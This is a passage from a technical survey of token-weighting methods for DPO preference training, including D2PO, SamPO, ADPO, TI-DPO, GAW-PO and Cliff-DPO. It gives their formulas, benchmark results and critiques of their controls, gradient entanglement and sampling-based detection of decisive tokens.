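The opening of a response can predict the annotator's preference without containing the reason for it. A response that begins with a misinterpretation of the question will probably be wrong later too, and the serious errors may appear only in that later text.

Shao et al. and Qi et al. both compared DPO-trained models with their starting models at each position. The KL divergence was highest in the first tokens and fell as the response went on. This shows where DPO changed the model, which isn't necessarily where the responses differed in quality. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. Shao et al. found probabilities of up to 0.9 late in responses, and at p = 0.9 the 2(1 − p) rule gives a gradient of 0.2. Plain DPO therefore already favours early tokens, and D2PO strengthens this.

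A decoding experiment gives better evidence that an answer's opening influences the rest of it. Qi and colleagues generated the first tokens of each answer with the DPO-trained model and the rest with its starting model. At the same overall KL divergence, these answers got higher rewards than answers generated by mixing the two models at every token. A good opening was apparently enough to lead the starting model to a better continuation. But the reward model scored the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show that only the opening matters to the preference.

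Giving the opening tokens more weight makes sense if they steer the rest of the response. The rule should fail when the decisive token comes late and doesn't depend on the opening. Suppose two 300-token solutions are identical for the first 250 tokens, and then one has an arithmetic error. The shared tokens cancel, leaving 50 to learn from. With γ = 0.98 and positions counted from the start of the response, D2PO gives the wrong number a weight of 0.006, and the last 50 tokens have a total weight of 0.2, compared with 50 in DPO. Training only on the first half would teach the model nothing, because the solutions' first halves are identical.

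D2PO's results come from chat data with few such pairs, so they don't test this weakness. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people want.

### Length bias and random sampling

Suppose one response has 100 tokens, the other has 200, and every token log-ratio is 0.01. The log-ratios sum to 1 and 2, so with β = 0.1 the longer response has an implicit reward 0.1 higher, although none of its tokens has a higher reward. The longer response also contributes twice as many token terms to the gradient. If the chosen responses are usually longer, training can make the model's responses longer without improving them.

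*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed SamPO, which drops random tokens from the longer response to correct this imbalance. In the example, each token in that response has a 50% chance of being kept. LD-DPO also reduces the imbalance by giving the extra tokens smaller weights.

| Method | Total weight, 100 tokens | Total weight, 200 tokens |
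|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100 | 200 |
| SamPO | 100 | 100 |
| Averaging, rescaled to the mean length | 150 | 150 |
| SimPO | 1 | 1 |
| D2PO, γ = 0.98, counted from the response | 43 | 49 |

D2PO therefore also removes most of the imbalance, which may explain why its answers were often shorter than DPO's.

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response and therefore learns more from it. But a larger margin m lowers σ(−m), which shrinks the gradient on each token. Shao and colleagues instead observed a higher loss when the chosen response was longer. The sign of the log-ratios can explain the difference. If every log-ratio in the example were −0.01, the longer response would have the lower implicit reward. Likelihood displacement makes negative log-ratios common, so pairs with longer chosen responses can keep a high loss and a large gradient on each token.

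To isolate the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one with longer chosen responses and one with shorter ones. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. Its average was 49.7 before preference training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
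|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

With shorter chosen responses, DPO's score on IFEval dropped to 6%. SamPO's sampling prevented this collapse and kept the score at 34%, but the model was no better than before training.

In the main experiments, SamPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 23.2% with DPO to 32.0% and shortened its answers from 422 to 375 tokens. On Reddit summaries, however, SamPO produced longer text than DPO, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54, although it had the higher win rate.

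On Tulu 2, SamPO reached a win rate of 17.6% when it kept random tokens and 14.3% when it kept the top-ranked ones. Average benchmark scores were also slightly higher with random tokens. At least for this ranking, choosing tokens deliberately worked no better than choosing them at random once both responses had the same number of tokens.

### Masking frequent tokens

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops the most common tokens from the DPO loss. Its method, ADPO, counts every token in both responses of 4,000 training pairs and gives a weight of 0 to any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. All others keep a weight of 1. About 50 tokens exceed the threshold, mostly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, line breaks and formatting marks. These tokens stay in the context that the model uses to predict later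 tokens.

The same mask applies to both responses, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels wouldn't change it. The mask therefore has no built-in bias towards either response, and a shared prefix still cancels.

The masked tokens make up 36% to 41% of the text in a set of UltraFeedback responses, depending on the tokenizer. To check how much information they carry, Saini and colleagues edited responses from another dataset and used the reward model PairRM to pick the better response in each pair. Its choices matched human labels on 67.8% of the full pairs, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed and 56.7% with the same number of random tokens removed. With only the frequent tokens left, agreement fell to 51.7%, about the level of guessing. Frequent tokens therefore seem less informative than average, but the edited responses are barely readable, so the test can't measure exactly how much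 less.

Frequent tokens can also be relevant. Saini and colleagues made a complete list with the same threshold but longer excerpts, and it contains the equals sign, the token that ends a response and several digits. For Qwen2.5, it includes the digits 0 to 5. If the right answer is 42 and the wrong one is 45, masking the listed tokens removes every digit in both answers, and therefore all direct training on the error.

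### What does lower gradient similarity mean?

The main reason for the mask is gradient entanglement. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the model in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g^+ \cdot (g^+ - g^-) = \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

Suppose $g^+$ has length 1 and $g^-$ has length 1.5. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the chosen response becomes less probable. If the similarity is 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the chosen response becomes more probable. Less similar gradients should therefore reduce likelihood displacement.

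Saini and colleagues calculated the similarity at several points during a DPO run, with and without the frequent tokens. Removing them lowered the average similarity every time, but part of this fall may make no difference to training. Tokens in a shared prefix add the same gradient to both responses. This gradient cancels out of $g^+ - g^-$, so masking those tokens lowers the measured similarity without changing the update's direction. A more direct test would track the chosen responses' probability during ADPO training.

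### Does ADPO beat estimated weights?

Saini and colleagues compared ADPO with several earlier methods. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, followed by Arena-Hard scores, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7, 52.1 | 50.4, 34.9 |
| SePO | 50.6, 52.3 | 50.7, 35.1 |
| SparsePO | 51.1, 52.6 | 51.4, 35.4 |
| TGDPO | 51.4, 52.8 | 52.0, 35.2 |
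| ADPO | 52.8, 53.4 | 53.1, 36.5 |

A list of about 50 common tokens did at least as well as weights from a trained oracle, learned masks or another DPO model. It beat the next-best method by only 0.4 to 1.4 points, but because the list is simpler, even a small lead raises doubts about the value of the other methods.

The choice of threshold makes the result less convincing. On the Llama model, masking about 25 tokens gave a win rate of 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below DPO. If the most frequent tokens were mostly noise, removing the top 25 should have helped. Scores from a reward model followed the same pattern, so an unreliable judge is probably not the cause.

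The random control is also too weak. Masking 50 random tokens from the vocabulary gave a win rate of 50.2%, almost the same as DPO, which is unsurprising because most tokens rarely occur. In one count, random selections needed about 21,000 different tokens to cover as much text as 52 frequent ones. Saini and colleagues did not train a model with these larger selections, so it is unclear whether dropping the same amount of text at random would have worked as well.

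### What a rule that ignores content can show

If one summary contains "offered 38k" and the other "offered 250k", D2PO gives both amounts the same weight when they appear at the same position. Better scores from a fixed rule can show only that some positions or common tokens are less useful on average in that dataset, or that the previous total weight was wrong, not that the rule has identified the wrong salary.

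Fixed rules are more informative as controls than as weighting methods. The unlikely tokens that ConfPO keeps are more common early in a response, so part of its selection may simply follow position. To check an estimated weight, one could replace it with the average weight for tokens at the same position, or for the same token across the dataset, while keeping each response's total weight unchanged. If the trained model does just as well, basing the weights on the content of each pair did not improve it.

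## Which rejected tokens should be spared to limit unwanted changes?

A wrong answer may consist mostly of correct steps. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked how many odd primes lie below 30. The model lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. DPO would lower the probability of every token in this answer, including the correct list of primes. Good answers that contain similar steps can then lose probability too, which is one cause of likelihood displacement.

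Removing the penalty altogether may also hurt performance. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more probable and the others less probable. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on the correct answers alone, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. One extra question on a 30-question benchmark accounts for half of that gap, so this is only weak evidence that penalties help.

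Between these extremes, a method can penalise some rejected tokens less than others. cDPO chooses these tokens by contrasting two models, and TD-DPO by comparing the text of the two responses. TI-DPO and GAW-PO use gradients, which can show how a change to one token affects the rest of the model.

### How a penalty on one token reaches others

With $g^+$ again the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, let $g_t^-$ be the gradient for a single rejected token. If chosen tokens keep a weight of 1 and rejected tokens have weights $w_t$, a small training step with learning rate η changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

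$$\eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-m) \Big[ \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \sum_t w_t\, \langle g_t^-, g^+ \rangle \Big]$$

With every weight equal to 1, this is the formula behind ADPO's mask. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived the formula in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and named the effect gradient entanglement. Written this way, the formula has a separate term for each rejected token. Penalising a token lowers the probability of the chosen response if the token's inner product with $g^+$ is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative.

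The model's last layer shows where these signs come from. This layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix to score every possible next token. If training changes only this matrix, the inner product for two tokens a and b is

$$\langle g_a, g_b \rangle = (\varepsilon_a \cdot \varepsilon_b)\,(h_a \cdot h_b)$$

where ε is the prediction error: a list with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities.

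Suppose that after "offered", the model gives "38k" and "250k" a probability of one half each. Their errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a dot product of −0.5, so penalising "250k" raises the probability of "38k". Suppose instead that both summaries continue with the same word, which also has a probability of one half. The errors are then identical, and their dot product is +0.5. If the hidden states are similar as well, penalising this word in the rejected summary also lowers its probability in the chosen one.

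Yuan and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train a small GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When both responses ended with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were often closely aligned.

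However, the formula did not fully predict these results. In the longer cases, the measured inner products were too small to explain why the chosen response's probability fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the formula's assumption of small steps. They also proposed learning a mask that keeps only the contrasting tokens, but they did not test it.

Opposing words don't always have opposing gradients. The calculation above keeps the hidden states fixed, but training changes them, which is why "No" lost probability when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer it to "Never". The gradient of a decisive token can therefore have a positive inner product with the gradient of the chosen response. Gradient direction shows whether penalising a token would make the chosen response less likely, not whether that token made the rejected response worse.

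Deng and colleagues use the last-layer formula in their method, NTHR. For each token in a wrong answer, NTHR adds up the inner products with the tokens of all the correct answers, and it reduces the penalty on tokens whose total is above a threshold. In the example about primes, the highest-scoring words included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens raised the probability of correct answers much more than removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

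NTHR's effect on benchmark scores is less clear. It raised the mathematics model's average from 41.1% to 41.9%, but most of that gain came from one extra correct answer on the 30-question benchmark. On four other combinations of model and training data, the gains were between 0.9 and 2.4 points. The random-token control covered only the probability of correct answers, not benchmark scores.

### TI-DPO: weights from gradient size

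*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights the tokens in both responses by how strongly they influence the model's output. The method, TI-DPO, appeared at ICLR 2026 and comes from a different group than SePO.

TI-DPO feeds a response into the model up to its second-last token and takes the highest score that the model gives to any possible next token. It then calculates how this score would change with each earlier token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input:

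$$I_i = \Big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \max_v L_v \Big\rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token i, $L_v$ is the final score for possible next token v, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A large $I_i$ means a small change to the token would strongly affect the final prediction.

This final prediction is often the full stop or the end of the response, and it contains no information about which response annotators preferred. Summing absolute values also discards the gradient's sign, so TI-DPO can't distinguish a token whose penalty would help the chosen response from one whose penalty would harm it.

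Because gradients can be noisy, TI-DPO mixes the scores with a fixed bell curve over positions:

$$w_t = \lambda\, \frac{I_t}{\sum_j I_j} + (1 - \lambda)\, P_t, \qquad P_t \propto \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{2} \Big( \frac{t - \mu}{T/4} \Big)^2 \right)$$

T is the length of the response, μ is its midpoint, and λ is 0.7. The curve gives the middle of the response about seven times as much weight as either end. If the weights average 1 over a long response, a token with an average gradient score has a weight of about 1.2 in the middle and 0.8 at the ends.

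Yang and colleagues justify the curve with evidence that models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs. But this evidence is about how models read long texts, and doesn't show that the middle of an answer determines whether people prefer it. D2PO improved on DPO with nearly the opposite rule, which gives the earliest tokens the most weight.

The scale of the weights is unclear. If each part of the formula sums to 1 over the tokens in a response, so do the weights, and with β = 0.1 a token in a 200-token response starts with an average of 1/200 of the push it gets in DPO. Yet the published examples include a weight of 1.00 on a single word. When Dutulescu and colleagues reran TI-DPO, they scaled the weights to average 1 in each response.

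### The triplet loss

TI-DPO adds a second loss that involves a third response, the anchor, which the policy generates during training using the chosen response as context. With $\rho_t$ as the anchor's token log-ratio, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\Big( 0,\; \sum_t (\rho_t - \rho_t^+)^2 - \sum_t (\rho_t - \rho_t^-)^2 + \alpha \Big)$$

The loss is meant to bring the anchor closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one by at least α. TI-DPO multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the weighted DPO loss.

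The distance compares log-ratios, not meanings, so two unrelated words count as identical if training has changed their probabilities by the same proportion. Squaring also removes the sign of the difference. If the anchor's log-ratio is 0.1 at some position, the triplet loss is the same whether the rejected token's log-ratio is −0.4 or 0.6. The triplet loss can therefore fall because a rejected token has become more probable, and only the weighted DPO loss counteracts this. At the first training step all log-ratios are zero, so the triplet loss has no gradient.

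### Do the weights or the triplet loss help more?

Yang and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They report average scores across six benchmarks of 62.3 for TI-DPO, 62.1 for GRPO and 57.7 for DPO. But their scores for the individual models average 61.9 for TI-DPO, slightly below GRPO. TI-DPO still leads DPO by 4.2 points on average, with leads of 6.0 points on HumanEval, 5.7 on IFEval and 5.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

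TI-DPO also lost less accuracy than DPO when some labels were wrong. With 40% of the labels noisy, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, while DPO's fell from 69.3% to 60.1%.

Yang and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller Llama model to separate the effect of the weights from that of the triplet loss. The table shows each version's average score across six categories: general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following and reliability.

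| Version | Triplet loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 54.0 |
| Random weights | Yes | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | Yes | 56.6 |
| TI-DPO's weights | No | 58.3 |
| Gradient weights without the bell curve | Yes | 58.5 |
| Full TI-DPO | Yes | 60.7 |

Removing the triplet loss lowers the score by 2.4 points, and replacing the weights with uniform ones lowers it by 4.1, so the weights seem to matter more. The table doesn't show how much the weights add by themselves, because it has no result for uniform weights without the triplet loss, which is close to plain DPO. If the uniform weights also had a different total, part of the 4.1-point drop could come from that.

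Setting λ to 0 tests the gradient scores more directly, because the weights then depend only on a token's position. The model scored 79.8% on GSM8K and 80.8% on IFEval, compared with 81.0% and 81.9% at the standard setting. Adding the gradient scores to the bell curve therefore gained only about 1 point on each benchmark, which is within sampling error.

Across 100 questions from each benchmark, the average of the five highest token weights correlated only weakly with whether the answer was correct, at between 0.18 and 0.35. The scores look more convincing in individual examples. In a bad answer to a question about headaches, the highest weights fell on "casually", "fine" and "painkillers", all part of the advice to take painkillers casually.

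Yang and colleagues also argue theoretically that TI-DPO's optimal policy uses less of its KL divergence on irrelevant tokens and gets more reward. They assume that most tokens contribute only noise and that TI-DPO gives these tokens weights close to zero. The second assumption takes for granted that the weights identify the irrelevant tokens, which is what needs to be shown. The bell curve also keeps weights in the middle of a response from being close to zero, even for irrelevant tokens.

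### GAW-PO: weights from gradient direction

In GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues score each rejected token by the direction of its gradient, and reduce the penalty on a token if penalising it would work against the chosen response. The score is based on the inner product in the formula above, with two changes.

GAW-PO first rescales the gradient of each chosen token. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently have small gradients, so a few surprising words would otherwise dominate the chosen direction. Dividing by $2(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability, corrects for this:

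$$G^+ = \sum_i \frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_i^+ \mid c_i^+)}{2(1 - p_i)} = \frac{1}{2} \nabla \sum_i \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

The right-hand side shows that the direction increases the summed log-odds of the chosen tokens. In log-odds, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 is about as large as a fall from 0.50 to 0.33. GAW-PO therefore also protects routine tokens, such as brackets and common word endings, that the model predicts almost perfectly. However, using log-odds means the score no longer measures the change in the chosen response's overall probability.

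GAW-PO also compares each rejected token with the average direction of all chosen responses in the dataset, $G_{\text{all}}^+$, and keeps the larger of the two inner products:

$$s_t = \max\big( \langle g_t^-, G^+ \rangle,\; \langle g_t^-, G_{\text{all}}^+ \rangle \big)$$

The dataset average can protect behaviour that many good responses share even if the paired response doesn't show it. The paired response determined the score for 79% of rejected tokens and the dataset average for the other 21%. Because the score is the maximum of the two, a token gets a negative score only if it conflicts with both directions. A token that strongly opposes its paired response but is unrelated to the dataset average therefore scores about zero.

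### Comparing gradients with a low-rank probe

A separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every rejected token would take far too much computation, so GAW-PO measures gradients over about 160 million parameters in an adapter initialised with PiSSA.

For each weight matrix in the model, PiSSA finds the 64 directions in which the matrix has its largest effect. It stores this part as the product of two thin matrices and subtracts it from the original matrix. The two parts still add up to the original, so the model's output stays the same. GAW-PO calculates gradients only for the thin matrices, which serve as a probe and are never trained. The later DPO run updates the full model. Dutulescu and colleagues chose PiSSA because earlier work found that training with it closely followed full training, but they did not check how well the probe's inner products match those of the full model.

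The method also avoids storing a gradient for each token. The inner product of a token's gradient with $G^+$ equals the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the model's parameters move slightly in the direction $G^+$. One forward-mode pass computes this rate, and so the score, for every token in a rejected response. GAW-PO needs one such pass for the paired direction and one for the dataset average.

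### The weights for three tokens

GAW-PO divides each score by the largest absolute score in the same response and turns the result into a weight:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|} \right)$$

Suppose the paired direction and the dataset average are both (1, 0), and a rejected response has three tokens whose gradients all have size 2. The table gives the push on each token at the start of training with β = 0.1. DPO's push would be 0.050 on each.

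| Gradient | Score | Normalised score | Weight | Push down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.013 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.037 |

A method based on the size of these gradients would treat all three tokens alike. GAW-PO penalises the conflicting token 2.7 times as hard as the aligned one, which is the largest ratio its formula allows. Even the conflicting token is penalised 27% less than in DPO, and the total weight falls from 3 to 1.5. One extreme score also moves the other tokens' weights towards 0.50. For example, scores of 10, 1 and −1 give weights of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.52.

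Tokens in a shared prefix have a net weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the tokens that GAW-PO spares most get the strongest upward push.

Three published examples show that the weights depend on context. In a chemistry answer, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. In a list of drug combinations, the start of a gene name that doesn't belong there gets a high weight, and the characters that complete the name get a low one. This fits the idea that the error occurs when the model begins the wrong word. AAO, which ignores context, would give every "acid" in a response the same weight.

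### Is it enough to weaken the whole penalty?

GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses, so it might help even if its choice of tokens contributed nothing. In the ADPO example, where the two gradients had lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, DPO made the chosen response less probable. Giving every rejected token GAW-PO's average weight of 0.489 makes the change proportional to 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, so the chosen response becomes more probable.

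Dutulescu and colleagues tested this at β = 0.002. In one control, every rejected token had a weight of 0.489. In another, each token had a random weight between 0 and 1, drawn before training. The table shows selected scores from the eleven benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and BBH tests reasoning.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
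|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| BBH | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| MBPP+ | 59.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Halving the penalty uniformly prevents most of the damage that DPO does at this β. Choosing the tokens by gradient adds another 2.1 points. This gain is stronger evidence for token weighting than exists for most methods in this field, because the uniform control has the same average weight.

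HumanEval+ supplies more than half of that advantage. Without it, GAW-PO's average lead over uniform weights is 1.0 point, and there is no consistent difference on the mathematics benchmarks. The HumanEval+ score is also sensitive to small changes in the method. In one variant, Dutulescu and colleagues still derived the weights from gradient alignment, but replaced the dataset average with the average directions of two groups of chosen responses. The score dropped to 63.0, almost the same as with uniform weights. With either four or eight groups, it returned to 75.6, and the overall average was 47.9. The 13-point gap on this benchmark may therefore depend on some narrow aspect of coding behaviour rather than on generally better credit assignment.

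The random control's weights vary more than GAW-PO's, which stay between 0.27 and 0.73. This makes the control less informative, because its lower scores could come from the wider spread as well as from choosing the wrong tokens. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights within each response would remove the difference in spread.

### Why DPO collapses at a small β

GAW-PO had its largest advantage over DPO in the β sweep on Olmo 3. The two methods scored about the same at high values of β. Below 0.02, where DPO collapsed, GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002. That was higher than DPO's best average in the sweep. Mathematics, reasoning and coding scores improved as β fell, while question answering stayed about level.

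At β = 0.002, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 1,000, so training pushes almost as hard on pairs the policy has already learned. A 300-token chosen response with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token can gain at most 240, even if every token reaches a probability of 1. At least 760 must therefore come from making the rejected response less likely, which can also make ordinary language less likely.

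With a smaller weight on rejected tokens, the loss penalises a general decline in the log-probabilities of both responses. Suppose an update lowers both by 100. DPO's margin doesn't change, but with a weight of 0.489 on rejected tokens, the margin falls by 0.10, so the loss rises and later updates oppose the decline. This probably explains why uniform weights recover so much of the performance.

The high score may also have another explanation. When β is very small, the push to make chosen tokens more likely hardly weakens during training, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Neither the uniform nor the random control completely removes the penalty on rejected tokens, so the tests don't show how much of the score comes from training on the chosen responses alone. On AIME 2024, both controls reached about 17%, up from 5.7% before preference training, so that gain doesn't depend on choosing the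 right tokens.

The sweep used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods, five times the rate in the standard DPO recipe for this model. A lower rate might have delayed DPO's collapse. In the main comparison at β = 0.1, DPO used the lower rate and averaged 41.0 against GAW-PO's 42.0, so the difference in rates weakens that comparison too.

### Cost and ageing weights

Calculating GAW-PO's weights for about 209,000 preference pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one full training run. The first model therefore takes about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as with DPO. But the weights can be reused, so a sweep over seven values of β takes 343 GPU-hours instead of 280, or 23% more. TI-DPO roughly doubles the compute needed for every run because each response needs an extra backward pass.

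Fixed weights can also become outdated, because a token that initially supported the chosen response may later conflict with it. This matters most at a small β, where the policy can move furthest from its starting point, yet GAW-PO scored best there. Either the initial directions remain useful for a long time, or much of the benefit comes from the weaker penalty, which doesn't become outdated.

### Which unwanted changes do these tests cover?

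GAW-PO's tests cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering tasks with checkable answers. They show that the method can prevent a severe loss of these skills at a small β, but not that it changes the model less overall. A policy can keep its benchmark scores while the style, length or tone of its responses changes considerably, and Dutulescu and colleagues describe the ability to move further from the reference model as an advantage.

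TI-DPO's tests are somewhat broader, since they include truthfulness, instruction following and the variety of generated text. TI-DPO's responses were less alike than DPO's, scoring 30.1% on a measure of overlap between different outputs, compared with 34.2% for DPO.

GAW-PO could make a model more or less safe. If both responses refuse a harmful request, sparing the words they share should help preserve refusals, which DPO made less frequent in experiments by Razin and colleagues. But a harmful answer can contain clear, well-organised instructions that resemble good responses elsewhere in the dataset, and the comparison with the dataset average would then reduce the penalty on those instructions. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test safety, open-ended conversation or calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration is especially worth testing at a small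 β, because training keeps raising the probability of chosen tokens long after the model has learned to rank the pair.

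## Do the weights find decisive tokens, and do the gains hold up?

Most token-weighting methods rest on the claims that the large weights fall on decisive tokens and that training with these weights produces a better model. Either claim can be true without the other. SamPO, which drops tokens at random, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 because it corrected an imbalance in length. Conversely, a method could identify the right word in every pair and still do harm, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

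### Measuring a token's effect by sampling

Researchers can measure a token's effect by having the model finish the response many times from just before the token and many times from just after it. If 60% of the attempts starting before the token succeed and 20% of those starting after it do, the token lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. This difference is close to the advantage that DPO's implicit token reward is supposed to learn. The method works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. For open-ended chat, a reward model would have to score the continuations, and its errors would affect the result.

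Sampling doesn't detect every decisive token, because it compares a token with what the model would otherwise have written, not with the worst possible replacement. For example, a digit is decisive if changing it would make the answer wrong. But if the model was certain to write that digit, the success rate is the same before and after it.

The critical tokens that Lin and colleagues located by sampling mark the point where a solution has no measurable chance left. The chance may have fallen well before that. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look instead for any sharp drop, even if the model can still recover. They sample 64 continuations after every token and call the share that reach the right answer $\hat P_t$. A token is a cliff token if

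$$\hat P_{t-1} - \hat P_t > 0.1 + 1.645\, \mathrm{SE}_t, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\hat P_{t-1}(1 - \hat P_{t-1}) + \hat P_t(1 - \hat P_t)}{64}}$$

$\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference between the two shares. The required drop varies from 18 to 24 percentage points and is largest when success rates are near 50%. If 40 of the 64 attempts succeed before a token, the token counts as a cliff when at most 24 succeed after it.

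### How common are cliff tokens?

Ko and colleagues tested seven Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems. The 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliff tokens, spread across 358 of them. For six of the seven models, cliff tokens were more common in wrong solutions than in correct ones. The sampling took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

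In one wrong solution, the model wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 when factorising 1,092, and most continuations after that 7 failed. In another solution, neither of the two cliffs was the arithmetic error. The success rate fell from 69% to 34% at the first cliff and from 44% to 16% at the second, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Of the solutions with a cliff, 32% still ended with the right answer.

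The researchers then sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each solution. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's wrong solutions to GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same benchmark, the rates were 38% and 36%, so there was almost no drop.

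For every wrong solution, restarting before the cliff also led to at least one success in 64 attempts. This is expected, because the definition of a cliff requires a success rate of at least 18% at that point. Restarting before a cliff also worked better than restarting before a critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons, but the same requirement explains much of that advantage.

### Many cliffs are sampling noise

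A drop of this size can also happen by chance. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a token, the rule still flags the token about 3 times in 1,000. A solution whose success rate stays near 50% for 300 tokens would therefore produce about one false cliff on average.

The paper's own classification shows how often this happens. It divides cliff tokens into three types, which make up different shares of the total in different models:

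| Type | Definition | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The most likely token, with a probability above about 99% | 48% | 22% |
| Uncertain | The most likely token, but with more doubt | 34% | 25% |
| Sampled-off | A token other than the most likely one | 18% | 53% |

A deterministic cliff can't lower the true success rate. All seven models sampled only from their most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 80% to 95%. A token with a probability of 99% is therefore the only candidate, and a model that continues from just before that token always writes it. The 64 continuations from before the token and the 64 from after it have the same true success rate, so any measured drop must come from chance or a technical fault. By this argument, about 29% of the 709 cliffs are false.

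Noise should affect the other types too. If it affects every kind of token equally often, it would account for roughly a third of the uncertain cliffs but only about 4% of the sampled-off ones.

The new continuations support this explanation. They showed an average fall in the success rate of 23 points at the first cliff in wrong solutions and 12 points in correct ones. In correct solutions by the three Qwen3 models, the fall was only 5 points, although a drop had to measure at least 18 points originally to count as a cliff. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only at every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this partly to drops followed by quick recoveries, but a single unlucky estimate would produce the same pattern.

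The argument about deterministic cliffs extends to other tokens. Even if the model could sample any token, writing one with probability p could change the success rate by at most 1 − p, because a share p of the continuations sampled from the preceding text would contain it anyway. A weight based on this effect should therefore be small wherever the policy is nearly certain of the token. This gives some support to ConfPO, which drops tokens the policy is confident about. The unlikely tokens it keeps aren't necessarily decisive, though, because many of them lead to equally good continuations.

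### Training on cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues also trained models on cliffs, using solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. At each cliff, they tried the ten most likely tokens and sampled 64 continuations from each. Each candidate that was not a cliff became the chosen token in a pair, with the original cliff token as the rejected one. Their method, Cliff-DPO, computes the loss on only those two tokens, which follow a shared prefix. The technical report on Microsoft's Phi-4 model (2024) had already used single-token pairs, with a fixed threshold for the drop.

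The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500. The results for trained models are averages over three training seeds.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.5 | 33.6 | 56.7 |
| DPO | 69.7 | 34.7 | 57.4 |
| cDPO | 71.8 | 37.6 | 60.6 |
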